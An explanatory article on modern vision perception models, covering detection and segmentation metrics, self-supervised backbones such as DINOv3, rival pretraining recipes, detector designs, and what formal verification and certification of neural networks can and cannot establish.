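# Recent vision models and whether they can be verified

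## What perception models do, and what it means to verify or certify one

A perception model is a neural network that turns camera images or other sensor data into information about a scene, such as where a pedestrian is standing, where the road ends or how far away a car is. Such models sort photographs, help read medical scans and supply information to the software that steers and brakes cars. Engineers have also proposed them for aircraft. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) describes a landing system in which a detector finds the runway in the camera image, a second step locates features such as the runway's corners, and a third estimates the aircraft's position from those features. An error in detecting the runway carries through to the position estimate.

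Large networks trained on very large image collections now lead most perception benchmarks. But whoever approves a braking system needs more than a high score to believe that it will behave as required in all the conditions it will meet, including ones nobody tried. Software engineers have established ways to provide such assurance for ordinary code, but methods for neural networks are less settled. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026), a report on an annual contest between verification tools, describes guarantees as essential for certification in safety-critical uses and network verification as an open problem. Researchers disagree about whether neural networks can be assured as well as ordinary code, and about whether safety requires it.

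### One street scene, four tasks

Take a photograph through a windscreen. It contains a road, some parked cars, a traffic cone and three pedestrians, one of them far away.

*Classification* assigns a label to the whole image ("street") or to a cropped piece of it ("pedestrian"). *Detection* draws a rectangle, the bounding box, around each object and attaches a label and a confidence score. *Semantic segmentation* labels every pixel as road, car, person and so on. A variant, instance segmentation, also separates one person's pixels from the next person's. *Depth estimation* gives a distance for each pixel. A braking system may need more than one of these to tell that the object ahead is a person and how far away the person is.

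Researchers score the outputs against hand-drawn labels. The basic measure for a box is *intersection over union* (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and hand-drawn boxes divided by the total area they cover. A perfect match gives an IoU of 1. Suppose an annotator drew a box 40 pixels wide and 100 tall around the nearest pedestrian, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6.

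Scoring a whole detector takes a second step. A predicted box is a true positive if its label is right and its IoU with a real object exceeds a threshold, often 0.5; otherwise it is a false positive. *Precision* is the share of predicted boxes that are true positives, and *recall* is the share of real objects that the detector found. The scorer ranks the boxes by confidence and recalculates precision and recall as it adds each box. If the detector produced three "pedestrian" boxes for the street scene, the ranking might look like this.

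| Box and confidence | What it covers | Result | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 0.95 | nearest pedestrian, IoU 0.6 | true positive | 1/1 | 1/3 |
| B, 0.90 | traffic cone | false positive | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| C, 0.80 | second pedestrian, IoU 0.9 | true positive | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The distant pedestrian has no box and counts as a false negative. *Average precision* (AP) condenses the table into one number. In Zouzou and colleagues' version, the scorer takes eleven recall levels (0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1) and notes for each the best precision the detector achieves at that recall or higher. Here that precision is 1 at the four levels up to 0.3, 2/3 at the next three, and 0 at the last four, which the detector never reaches. The AP is the mean of these eleven values, (4 × 1 + 3 × 2/3 + 4 × 0) / 11, or about 0.55. *Mean average precision* (mAP) is the mean AP over object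 classes. If pedestrians and cars were the only classes and the detector had an AP of 0.85 on cars, its mAP would be 0.70. A real evaluation pools the boxes from thousands of images and may use more recall levels.

Raising the threshold to 0.75 makes box A a false positive, which cuts the pedestrian AP from 0.55 to 0.12 even though the boxes are unchanged. Because AP depends so much on the threshold, many benchmarks report mAP averaged over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

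Segmentation uses the same idea on pixels. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) introduced a standard benchmark of street scenes from 50 cities. It defines the IoU of a class as TP / (TP + FP + FN), where the terms are the numbers of true positive, false positive and false negative pixels over the whole test set. The mean over all classes, 19 in this case, is the *mIoU*. If a test set has 9,800 pixels of road and 200 of a pedestrian, and a model's only mistake is to label half the pedestrian as road, the road's IoU is 9,800 / 9,900, or 0.99, and the pedestrian's is 100 / 200, or 0.5. The mIoU is then about 0.75, even though 99% of the pixels are labeled correctly.

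None of these scores is a safety requirement. Cordts and colleagues note that pixel IoU favours objects that fill a large part of the image, and they add a variant that gives small objects more weight. For landing, Zouzou and colleagues want the predicted box to enclose the entire runway, because the later steps need its corners. A box can have a high IoU and still cut off part of the runway. The labels also vary between annotators. When two Cityscapes annotators independently marked the same 30 images, they agreed on 96% of the pixels.

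### What training fixes

A neural network is a chain of simple arithmetic steps. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The most common one in verification work is the *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone, written ReLU(z) = max(0, z). For example, if a unit has weights 3 and −2 and bias 0.1, inputs of 0.2 and 0.5 give 0.6 − 1.0 + 0.1 = −0.3, so the unit outputs 0. If the first input rises to 0.6, the sum is 0.9 and the unit outputs 0.9. Without the nonlinear function, any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum. A ReLU network is instead a function made of flat pieces joined at creases, and many verification tools exploit this structure.

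Layers differ in which inputs they combine. A convolution applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so each output depends only on a neighbourhood of pixels. Attention, the main operation in vision transformers, updates each patch of the image using information from all the patches, with weights that the network computes from the image itself.

The designers choose the number of layers, how they connect and what counts as an error. Training sets the weights and biases. An algorithm runs the network on example images, measures the error, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it, and repeats this a great many times. The weights usually don't change after training, so the trained network is a fixed mathematical function from images to outputs.

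### A braking function, with and without a learned part

The words testing, validation, verification and certification are easy to run together, and a concrete system helps to keep them apart. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, built an emergency-braking demonstrator called SMIRK that runs in a driving simulator. Its radar picks out objects ahead, ordinary code computes the time to collision, and the system considers braking when that time falls below four seconds. Leave out the camera for a moment and the core of such a function fits on one line, with *d* for distance in metres and *v* for closing speed in metres per second:

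`brake = (v > 0) and (d < 4 * v)`

*Testing* means running the function on chosen inputs and checking the results. At 10 metres per second, it should brake at 30 metres but not at 60. *Formal verification* means proving that the function meets a specification on every input in a stated set. Here the specification is "brake whenever the time to collision, *d*/*v*, is below four seconds", and one step of algebra proves that the function meets it at all positive speeds. *Validation* means checking whether four seconds is the right rule. Borg and colleagues checked their rule by calculating braking distances at different speeds. *Certification* is a decision by an authority or assessor, based on submitted evidence, that the product meets the safety rules for its use.

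Fields differ in how they use "verification" and "validation". In safety standards, "verification" often means any check against a requirement, including tests. In machine learning, a "validation set" is a group of images that researchers set aside to compare models during development.

SMIRK should brake for pedestrians, however, and not for every object on the radar, so a learned detector examines the camera image and the line becomes:

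`brake = pedestrian(image) and (v > 0) and (d < 4 * v)`

The algebra still holds for the second half, but everything now depends on `pedestrian(image)`, which needs a different kind of requirement. Borg and colleagues require the whole system to brake "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. For the detector, they set percentages. For example, it may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, and in 99% of five-frame sequences it may miss a pedestrian in at most one frame. Testing can check these figures on images kept out of training. Validation involves deciding whether 7% is good enough and how to trade missed pedestrians against "ghost braking" for nothing, which a driver has almost no chance to counteract. It must also include a search for hazardous situations that nobody has listed yet.

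Formal verification requires a more precise claim than a percentage score. In the contest that Ladner and colleagues describe, each problem consists of a network, a condition on the inputs, a condition that the outputs must satisfy, and a time limit. A tool scores by proving the property or producing a counterexample. A common property is local robustness, which means that the label for a given photograph must stay the same under every change to the pixels of at most a stated size. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking software, explains that a test-set score counts successes on a sample, whereas a proof establishes whether any input in the declared set can change the output.

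Certification may not involve such a proof. The US standard for automatic emergency braking, FMVSS 127, sets requirements for the vehicle, which must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness and brake for them at up to 45 mph (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026). Manufacturers certify their own compliance. On 24 November 2026 the road-safety regulator, NHTSA, proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited tests of model-year 2025 cars in which braking systems struggled at high speeds and in low light. Ordinary testing revealed these performance failures before any question of proof arose.

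### Soundness and completeness

How far a proof can be trusted depends on the program that produces it. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the usual definitions. A verifier is *sound* if every property it reports as true is true, and *complete* if it reports every true property as true. A verifier that is both always reaches the right answer, given enough time.

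Suppose the property to verify is that "pedestrian" keeps the highest score under every permitted change to an image, and this property holds because the label's lead over the next one never falls below 0.2. A fast verifier may compute only a cautious lower bound on that lead. A bound of 0.1 proves the property, but with a bound of −0.3 the verifier returns "unknown", even though the property holds. The verifier is sound because its bound never exceeds the true lead, but incomplete because it can fail to prove a true property. A slower tool can split the set of inputs into smaller pieces and tighten the bounds until it reaches an answer. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists one such tool, PyRAT, whose developers describe it as complete for ReLU networks.

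Testing can be classified the same way. Szász and colleagues observe that a search for failures that reports "true" whenever it finds none is complete, because it will never find a failure where none exists. It is also unsound, because it may have missed a real failure. An unsound answer is the more dangerous kind for safety, and the contest's scoring reflects this. A correct answer earns 10 points, a timeout earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150.

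Even sound tools can be wrong about a deployed network, because they normally reason about an ideal network that computes with exact real numbers, while the deployed one rounds. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0 in single-precision arithmetic and 1 in double precision. Szász and colleagues used such discrepancies to build networks that behave one way in the ideal model and another way on particular hardware or software, and these networks misled every verifier they tested. Without an attacker, rounding matters mostly where two labels are nearly tied, but a claim about a deployed system still has to account for it.

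### What "purely data-driven" means

A *purely data-driven* model gets its behaviour from training on examples and contains no written rules or physical model to check against a requirement. SMIRK's pedestrian detector is purely data-driven, but SMIRK as a whole is not, because its collision timing and braking logic are ordinary code.

A braking rule is easier to change and check than a trained detector. To brake at five seconds instead of four, an engineer edits one constant, and a reviewer can trace it to a specific requirement. No single line of code can be edited to make the detector recognise people in wheelchairs, so the engineer has to collect more images and train it again. Retraining may change every weight in the network, so the engineer then has to check again that the detector still handles cyclists and children.

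Aviation software rules depend on this kind of tracing in both directions, from requirement to code and back. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that such tracing fails for trained networks, and quotes an earlier aviation study's finding that the link between requirements and implementation is "statistical rather than deterministic". The article also cites non-deterministic output as a cause, which is imprecise, because a typical detector with fixed weights gives the same answer to the same image, apart from small rounding effects. Its stronger argument is that the requirements specify neither the weights nor the training process that produces them. A reviewer can't trace a single weight in the detector to a requirement, as they can a line of the braking code, so reading the weights one by one reveals almost nothing about whether the detector is fit for its job.

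That leaves the behaviour of the whole network to be judged, which is difficult for several reasons. Tests and road mileage cover only a sample of the situations a model will meet, and even a very large sample can miss rare failures. Specifications are missing because nobody has defined in terms of pixels what counts as a pedestrian. Proofs can take a great deal of computation because exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case. The guarantees that researchers do obtain are often weak, covering only tiny changes to single images or holding only with a stated probability. Finally, the certification rules were designed for software that people write line by line, so they do not fit neural networks.

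## How large image encoders are trained without labels

A detector trained only on labeled examples is limited to the images people have had time to label. Developers of the largest perception models get around this limit by training in two stages. They first train a *backbone*, a large network that turns an image into vectors of numbers called features. This stage is *self-supervised*, meaning that the images have no labels and the training targets come from the images themselves. The developers then add a smaller network, the decoder, and train it on labeled boxes, masks or depths. Many systems can share one backbone, so a flaw in it can affect all of them.

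DINOv3 is a leading example of a large image encoder trained without labels. Meta released it in August 2025 with a preprint, *DINOv3* (2025). A journal published the reviewed version, *DINOv3* by Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2026), the following April.

### From patches to features

DINOv3's main backbone is a vision transformer (ViT). It first cuts the image into square patches 16 pixels wide, so a 512 × 512 image gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A learned matrix turns these values into a vector called the patch's *embedding*, which has 4,096 numbers in the largest model. The network also adds a vector called the *class token*, which belongs to no patch and is used to collect information about the whole image.

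The patches then exchange information through attention. The network multiplies each embedding by three learned matrices to produce a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. Queries and keys determine how much each patch draws on each of the others, and values are the content that passes between them. With the queries of all patches stacked as the rows of a matrix Q, and the keys and values likewise in K and V, the operation is

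`Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V`

The product QKᵀ is a square table with one score for every pair of patches. Dividing the scores by the square root of *d*, the length of a query, stops them from growing as queries get longer. The softmax exponentiates every score and then divides each row by its total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. Multiplying by V then gives each patch a weighted average of the values. Suppose a patch on a pedestrian's knee has scaled scores of 2 with a patch on the same person's coat, 1 with a patch on a shoe and 0 with a patch of road. If these were the only patches, the weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the knee's new vector would come mostly from the coat.

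The largest DINOv3 model runs 32 of these operations in parallel, each with its own matrices and *d* = 128. A small feed-forward network then processes every patch separately. These two steps form a block, and the model stacks 40 blocks. The last block outputs a feature vector for each patch, which suits segmentation and depth estimation, and the final class token, which suits classification.

For *N* patches, the score table has *N*² entries. With 1,024 patches, that is about a million entries per operation, or 1.3 billion over the whole network. Doubling an image's width and height gives four times as many patches and a table 16 times as large. Computation in the other layers grows only in proportion to *N*, and in a big model it accounts for most of the total at moderate image sizes. According to Siméoni and colleagues' figures, going from 256 to 512 pixels a side raises the largest model's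 computation from 3,550 to 14,515 billion operations, about 4.1 times. The weights in the table also depend on the image, which makes attention harder to bound in a proof than a fixed weighted sum.

### A student and a teacher

Training needs a target, and without labels the target has to come from another network. DINOv3 uses two copies of the same transformer. The *student* learns in the ordinary way, by reducing an error. The *teacher* is a running average of past students. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception*, write the update as

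`teacher ← λ · teacher + (1 − λ) · student`

with λ close to 1, so the teacher changes slowly and gives the student a fairly stable target.

The first part of the error concerns whole images. The training program cuts two large crops and eight small ones from each picture. For each crop, a network assigns probabilities, summing to 1, to roughly 256,000 learned, unnamed categories called prototypes. The student must match, from one crop, the probabilities that the teacher produced from another. The error is the cross-entropy, −Σ *p*(teacher) log *p*(student). With only two prototypes, if the teacher outputs 0.9 and 0.1 and the student outputs 0.6 and 0.4, the error is 0.55. It falls to 0.33 if the student matches the teacher exactly. To keep the error low, the student has to produce similar outputs for a pedestrian's upper body and for the whole street corner where the person stands.

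Patches have a separate error term, known as iBOT. The program hides some patches from the student but shows the teacher the complete crop. The student must then predict the teacher's description of each hidden patch, not its pixel colours. If the knee is hidden, the student has to infer it from the coat and the shoe.

Both networks could reduce these errors by giving the same answer for every image. DINOv3 prevents this by rebalancing the teacher's outputs so that a batch of images spreads over many prototypes. A further term, KoLeo, pushes the features of different images apart. The total is

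`L = L_DINO + L_iBOT + 0.1 · L_KoLeo`

where the first term is the whole-image error. No term in this formula refers to a pedestrian, a road or a distance. Whatever the backbone encodes about them is a by-product.

Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski (2026), in *Two Global Crops Suffice*, tested which parts of the training recipe produce useful features by removing them one at a time. They trained a medium-sized ViT on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, and tested how well it could match a marked point on one object, such as the tip of a dog's ear, to the same point on another dog. The full recipe matched 42.5% of points correctly. Without the hidden-patch term the score was 32.0%, and with only the two large crops it was still 31.2%. The hidden-patch term alone scored 6.8%, and pairing crops from two different images of the same category scored 7.3%. Agreement between two views of the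 same scene is therefore essential, and predicting hidden patches improves the result. Sunagad and colleagues caution that the hidden-patch term may matter more with larger datasets.

### Choosing the images

Siméoni and colleagues started from about 17 billion public Instagram images. They clustered the images by visual similarity and sampled 1.7 billion evenly across the clusters, so that common subjects did not crowd out rare ones. They added several public collections, including ImageNet without its labels, and 28.5 million images that resembled those in selected research datasets. The model has 6.7 billion parameters, and its main training run took a million steps of 4,096 images each.

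To measure what the selection contributed, the team trained the same 7-billion-parameter model for 200,000 steps on different selections of images. With 1.7 billion random images, a simple classifier on top of the model's features reached 84.8% on ImageNet and 70.1% on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal species. With the final mixture, which is about the same size, it reached 87.2% and 87.0%. A set of 139 million images, all chosen for their resemblance to research datasets, also beat the random set, scoring 86.7% and 86.0% with about a twelfth as many images.

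Even when nobody labels the training images, people choose which datasets those images should resemble. Fu and colleagues used a similar method for their own backbone, and their reference datasets included ADE20k, Cityscapes and NYUv2, three of the benchmarks on which they later report scores. High scores on those benchmarks are weaker evidence of performance on roads or sensors that no reference dataset covers.

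### How patch features decay, and what Gram anchoring does

Siméoni and colleagues found that longer training kept improving DINOv3's classification but eventually made its patch features worse. Segmentation scores peaked after about 200,000 steps and then fell, ending below their early level in the 7-billion-parameter model. Early in training, a patch on an object is similar mainly to other patches on that object. Later, unrelated patches start to resemble it, and all patches become more similar to the class token, a vector that describes the whole image. Such a vector helps classify the scene but doesn't help find the edges of an object in it, such as a pedestrian.

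*Gram anchoring* corrects this by comparing the student with an early checkpoint, the Gram teacher. Let X_S be the matrix whose rows are the student's patch features, each scaled to length 1, and X_G the same for the Gram teacher. The added loss is

`L_Gram = ‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²_F`

Each entry of X Xᵀ, the Gram matrix, is the similarity of two patches. The subscript F means that the loss squares the differences between the two matrices and adds them up. If the early checkpoint gave a pedestrian patch and a road patch a similarity of 0.1 and the student now gives them 0.6, that pair appears twice in the matrix and adds 2 × 0.5² = 0.5 to the loss. The features can still change, since rotating all of them together leaves every similarity, and therefore the loss, unchanged. The student can keep what it has learned since the checkpoint as long as it restores the earlier similarities between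 patches.

The team switched this loss on after a million steps, when the patch features had already deteriorated, and 10,000 further steps restored the pattern. The best version also gives the Gram teacher images at twice the usual resolution and shrinks the resulting feature maps, which smooths them. On ADE20k, a segmentation benchmark with 150 categories, the mIoU rose from 50.3 to 55.7. Depth error on NYUv2, a set of indoor scenes, fell from 0.307 to 0.281 metres, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 88.2% to 88.0%. When the team took the Gram teacher from the end of the long run instead, the ADE20k score was 54.9. Developers found the decay by testing the features on labeled tasks during training, and nobody had predicted it from the loss formula.

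A model of this size is too slow for most vehicles, so Siméoni and colleagues also *distilled* it. They trained smaller models, called students, to reproduce the outputs of the finished model, which served as a fixed teacher. This time the patch features did not decay. The students range from 21 million to 840 million parameters. The largest, ViT-H+, scores 54.8 on ADE20k, compared with the teacher's 55.9, and uses about an eighth of the arithmetic.

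### What the frozen-backbone scores measure

Siméoni and colleagues report 66.1 mAP on COCO, the standard benchmark for detecting everyday objects, and 63.0 mIoU on ADE20k, both with a *frozen* backbone, meaning that its weights stay fixed while the decoder trains. The system as a whole still needs labels.

For COCO, the team trained a 100-million-parameter detector on the backbone's features, first using Objects365, a larger set of hand-drawn boxes, and then COCO's 118,000 training images. The 66.1 score also depends on running the system on each image at several sizes and combining the results; a single pass gives 65.6. The best earlier system scored 66.0, so the gain on COCO is tiny. The lead is larger on COCO-O, at 66.4 against 64.0. COCO-O shows the same kinds of object under six types of distribution shift, such as unusual image styles.

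For ADE20k, the trained part was much bigger, with 927 million parameters. It was trained on two other labeled datasets before ADE20k's own 20,000 training images. It scores 63.0, again averaged over several image sizes, which equals the previous record, and 62.6 in a single pass. One linear layer on the frozen features scores 55.9. This lower score is a better measure of the backbone, since a single layer can do little except read out what the features already contain. Researchers call this test a *linear probe*, and most comparisons between backbones rely on it.

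### Rival recipes

Image-text training takes its targets from captions. One network encodes the picture and another encodes the text, and training brings the vectors of matching pairs together while pushing those of mismatched pairs apart. Google's SigLIP 2 and Meta's Perception Encoder were both trained this way, on more than 40 billion image-text pairs according to Siméoni and colleagues. They are slightly more accurate than DINOv3 on ImageNet classification (89.1% and 89.3% against 88.4%), but they score only 42.7 and 38.9 with a linear probe on ADE20k. A caption such as "people crossing a street" describes the whole picture, so the network can match it without identifying which patches contain the people.

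Meta's V-JEPA models learn from video by predicting hidden regions. Like iBOT, they predict features and not pixels. *OmniRAS* (2026), a study of surgical video, explains the advantage: the network need not reconstruct details that it can't infer, such as smoke or glare, and can concentrate on how instruments and tissue are arranged. V-JEPA 2 learned motion well but location poorly. Its successor, which Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026), in *V-JEPA 2.1*, introduced, also has to predict features at the visible positions. *Human-JEPA* (2026) gives the loss as

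`L = |predicted − teacher|, hidden patches + λ · |predicted − teacher|, visible patches`

Fu and colleagues report that, at about a billion parameters, the ADE20k score rose from 24.4 for V-JEPA 2 to 47.8 for V-JEPA 2.1. The targets can still drift along with the student, so *Human-JEPA* takes the targets for visible patches from a frozen copy of the starting network, which is similar to Gram anchoring. *OmniRAS* adds that a falling training loss does not by itself indicate better features, because the features that define the target are also changing.

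LingBot-Vision, which the company Robbyant released in July 2026, uses object boundaries in its training. Fu and colleagues, who built it, argue that hiding patches at random wastes effort on blank wall and sky, which the student can fill in from the surroundings. Their teacher predicts where boundaries run, and a statistical test discards lines that could have arisen by chance. The program then hides every patch that a remaining line crosses. The student must predict the teacher's ordinary output for those patches, as well as the distance and direction of the boundary.

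A small experiment on ImageNet images supports the idea. With the rest of the recipe unchanged, the boundary target cut the NYUv2 depth error from 0.474 to 0.446 metres. Hiding the boundary patches without training the student to predict the boundary gave an error of 0.481 metres, slightly worse than the baseline. The improvement therefore comes from predicting the boundary, not from hiding those patches.

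### What has overtaken DINOv3

Fu and colleagues give linear-probe scores for all these models. The scores are mIoU for the first three benchmarks and depth error in metres for the last two, where lower is better. KITTI contains driving scenes.

| Backbone | Parameters | ADE20k | Cityscapes | VOC | NYUv2 | KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 7 billion | 55.9 | 81.1 | 86.6 | 0.309 | 2.346 |
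| LingBot-Vision | 1.1 billion | 53.5 | 79.6 | 87.5 | 0.296 | 2.552 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 2 billion | 47.9 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 0.307 | 2.461 |
| SigLIP 2 | 1 billion | 42.7 | 64.8 | 72.7 | 0.494 | 3.273 |
| Perception Encoder | 2 billion | 38.9 | 61.1 | 69.2 | 0.590 | 4.119 |

LingBot-Vision most clearly beats DINOv3, a model six times its size, on indoor depth estimation, where its error is 0.013 metres (about 4%) lower. Its 0.9-point lead on VOC, an older segmentation benchmark, is less secure because DINOv3's own 300-million-parameter student scores 88.1 elsewhere in the same paper, higher than either large model. DINOv3 remains ahead on ADE20k and both driving benchmarks.

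*Learning from Next-Frame Prediction* (October 2026) presents VANE, a video-trained model that beats V-JEPA 2.1 by 3.2 points on ADE20k and 3.6 on Cityscapes. Added to the scores in the table, those margins would put VANE at about 51 and 77 at most, still below DINOv3. The video models are strong at recognising actions. On Something-Something V2, where the label depends on how things move, V-JEPA 2 already beat DINOv3 in Siméoni and colleagues' tests, 75.4% to 70.8%.

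Gaps of less than a point need caution because they can depend on the probe's setup. Siméoni and colleagues report that SigLIP 2 beats DINOv3 on ImageNet by 0.7 points, while Fu and colleagues, using a different procedure, report that it trails by 0.5 points.

### Architecture, data and scale

The leading backbones differ in several ways, so a ranking alone can't show why one performs best. The most useful comparisons hold one factor fixed.

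Siméoni and colleagues trained ConvNeXts, which are modern convolutional networks, as students of the 7-billion-parameter model and compared them with ConvNeXts trained on labeled ImageNet images. In a frozen test on ADE20k, the smallest student scored 42.7, compared with 24.8 for its label-trained counterpart, and the largest scored 47.8, compared with 33.3. Each pair had the same architecture, so the whole gain came from the training. A robotics team reports a similar pattern for outdoor scenes in the *Technical Report for the ICRA 2026 GOOSE 2D Fine-Grained Semantic Segmentation Challenge* (2026). A 3-billion-parameter network trained with labels scored 66.05%, while DINOv3's ViT-H+, with 840 million parameters, scored 74.68%. Among transformers of the same size that differed only in pretraining, scores varied by 4.7 points.

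Architecture still matters. Within the DINOv3 family, a ViT and a ConvNeXt, each with 29 million parameters and trained from the same teacher, score 48.8 and 42.7 on ADE20k. The ViT needs about four times as much arithmetic at 512 pixels, which explains part of the difference but probably not all of it, because the largest ConvNeXt uses nearly twice as much arithmetic as that small ViT and scores only 47.8. Refinements within one architecture make much less difference. In Fu and colleagues' controlled experiment, a newer way of encoding patch positions lowered the depth error by 0.003 metres, about a tenth of the reduction from the boundary target.

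Larger encoders don't always perform better. In Siméoni and colleagues' tests, Web-DINO, an earlier model with 7 billion parameters, scores 42.7 on ADE20k, while DINOv3's predecessor DINOv2, with 1.1 billion parameters, scores 49.5. In Sunagad and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet alone, the matching score rose from 24.8% with a small ViT to 42.5% with a large one. An even larger ViT did not improve it further, which they attribute to overfitting.

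Adding training objectives does not always improve an encoder. *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources* (2026) combined DINOv2's losses with hidden-pixel reconstruction, which raised scores on three segmentation benchmarks by 0.4 to 0.7 mIoU. Adding an image-denoising task mostly made the results worse.

On this evidence, recent progress owes more to the choice of training target and images than to network design. Scale makes good training more effective, and small models benefit from scale indirectly. For example, ViT-H+ has only 840 million parameters, but it learned from a teacher model with 6.7 billion.

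### Images unlike the training set

A backbone trained on web photographs may later be used on images from a very different sensor. In *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection*, Gharbage, Teulière and colleagues (2026) tested this with small ConvNeXts that differed only in their pretraining, which used either DINOv3 distillation or ImageNet labels. The tasks included finding flaws in steel and rubber parts in colour photographs and defects in metal castings in X-ray images.

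With frozen backbones, DINOv3 had no clear advantage, even though a similar pair of networks had differed by 17.9 points on ADE20k. When the team *fine-tuned* the backbones (let their weights change too), the DINOv3 version learned faster and finished ahead on the colour images. On the X-rays, the version trained on ImageNet labels did better whether frozen or fine-tuned. The X-ray test used one dataset with 706 training images and only the smallest type of ConvNeXt, so a large DINOv3 transformer might do better. Still, a lead on web photographs doesn't necessarily carry over to other kinds of image.

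Encoders trained without labels do well in some unfamiliar domains. Siméoni and colleagues trained a second 7-billion-parameter model on 493 million satellite images and found that the original model, trained on web images, matched or beat it on many land-cover and object recognition tasks. The satellite model was better at estimating tree height. Spencer, Wang and Chen used frozen backbones to identify the stages of cataract operations on video (*Data-Efficient Surgical Phase Segmentation in Small-Incision Cataract Surgery*, 2026). The largest DINOv3 reached 83.4% accuracy, compared with 79.8% for the better of two networks trained on labels and 77.9% for the better V-JEPA 2 model.

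Spencer and colleagues then adapted some of the backbones with 1,000 unlabeled videos of a related cataract operation and a smaller labeled set. The smallest DINOv3 in the study improved from 78.4% to 81.3%, but the next size up fell from 82.2% to 81.3%, and V-JEPA 2 fell from 77.9% to 71.5%. Training on images from even a closely related procedure can make a backbone worse at its intended task, and the developers could tell only by testing it again.

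## How current detectors and segmenters work and how well they score

A backbone produces a feature vector for every patch of an image, but a braking system needs a list of objects. The list has no natural order, and its length varies with the number of objects in the image. Current detectors handle this in two main ways. Transformer detectors have a fixed number of slots and learn to output one object, or nothing, in each. Grid detectors predict a box at every position in the image, which gives several boxes per object, and most of these detectors then delete the duplicates.

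### Matching queries to objects

The slots in a transformer detector are vectors called *object queries*, which the detector DETR introduced in 2020. A typical detector has 300. They pass through a decoder, a stack of attention layers that update each query with information from the image features and the other queries. A small network then turns each query into a box and a set of class scores.

To measure the error during training, the program must first decide which query should have reported which object. Suppose the first two pedestrians in the street scene are walking side by side, so their boxes overlap, and the third is far away. Four queries have produced boxes, and the last box is around the traffic cone. The table gives the error for each possible pairing, which here is 1 − IoU. Real detectors also count errors in the label and position of the box.

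| | First pedestrian | Second pedestrian | Third pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| Query 2 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Query 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Query 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Taking the lowest-cost pair first would match query 1 to the first pedestrian and leave query 2 with the second, whom its box barely touches, for a total cost of 0.33 + 0.86 + 0.50 = 1.69. Matching query 2 to the first pedestrian and query 1 to the second lowers the total to 0.40 + 0.46 + 0.50 = 1.36. With 300 queries and three objects there are about 27 million possible assignments, but a standard method, the Hungarian algorithm, finds the one with the lowest total without trying them all.

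Training then moves each matched query's box towards its object and teaches the remaining queries, including query 4, to output "no object". If two queries predict a box around the same pedestrian, only one can be the match and the other adds to the error, so the detector learns not to produce duplicates. When the detector is in use, there are no true boxes to match, so the software keeps every query whose score exceeds a threshold.

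Early detectors of this kind were accurate but slow. *RF-DETR* (Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a fast one, built on a DINOv2 backbone, and trains thousands of versions at once. Each training step picks a random image resolution, patch size, number of decoder layers, number of queries and attention window, then updates a single shared set of weights. An engineer can later choose the combination that fits a time limit without retraining the model. On an Nvidia T4, the graphics processor that most of these papers use for timing, the "nano" version takes 2.3 milliseconds per image and scores 48.0 mAP on COCO, while the "2XL" version takes 17.2 milliseconds and scores 60.1.

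Most of the improvement came from pretraining. The team started from an older detector that scored 52.6 and lost a point by adopting gentler training settings. Switching to the DINOv2 backbone then added 2.0 points, longer training on labeled boxes added 0.7, and the random configurations added 0.3.

*RT-DETRv4* (Liao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a large backbone only as a teacher for a detector that has its own small convolutional backbone. During training, an extra loss term pushes the detector's deepest feature map towards the features that a frozen DINOv3 computes for the same image. The detector doesn't need DINOv3 after training, so it runs as fast as it would have without a teacher. The largest version reaches 57.0 mAP at 78 frames a second on a T4, while DEIM, the detector it builds on, scores 56.5 at the same speed. In a shorter experiment, applying the extra loss to the deepest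 map alone added half a point, and applying it to earlier layers as well added nothing.

### Predicting on a grid

The YOLO family ("you only look once") uses the grid design. For an image 640 pixels square, its detectors use three grids with cells 8, 16 and 32 pixels wide, which gives 6,400 + 1,600 + 400 = 8,400 positions. At each position the network predicts a box and a score for every class. A nearby pedestrian covers many cells, and several of them will produce a box for that person.

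*Non-maximum suppression* (NMS) removes the duplicates. The program keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box of the same class whose IoU with it exceeds a threshold, and repeats the process with the remaining boxes. With a threshold of 0.6, the program correctly deletes one of two boxes around the same pedestrian if their IoU is 0.8. But if one pedestrian stands almost directly behind another and their boxes have an IoU of 0.65, it deletes a correct detection, because overlap alone doesn't show whether two boxes contain the same person. NMS also adds processing time.

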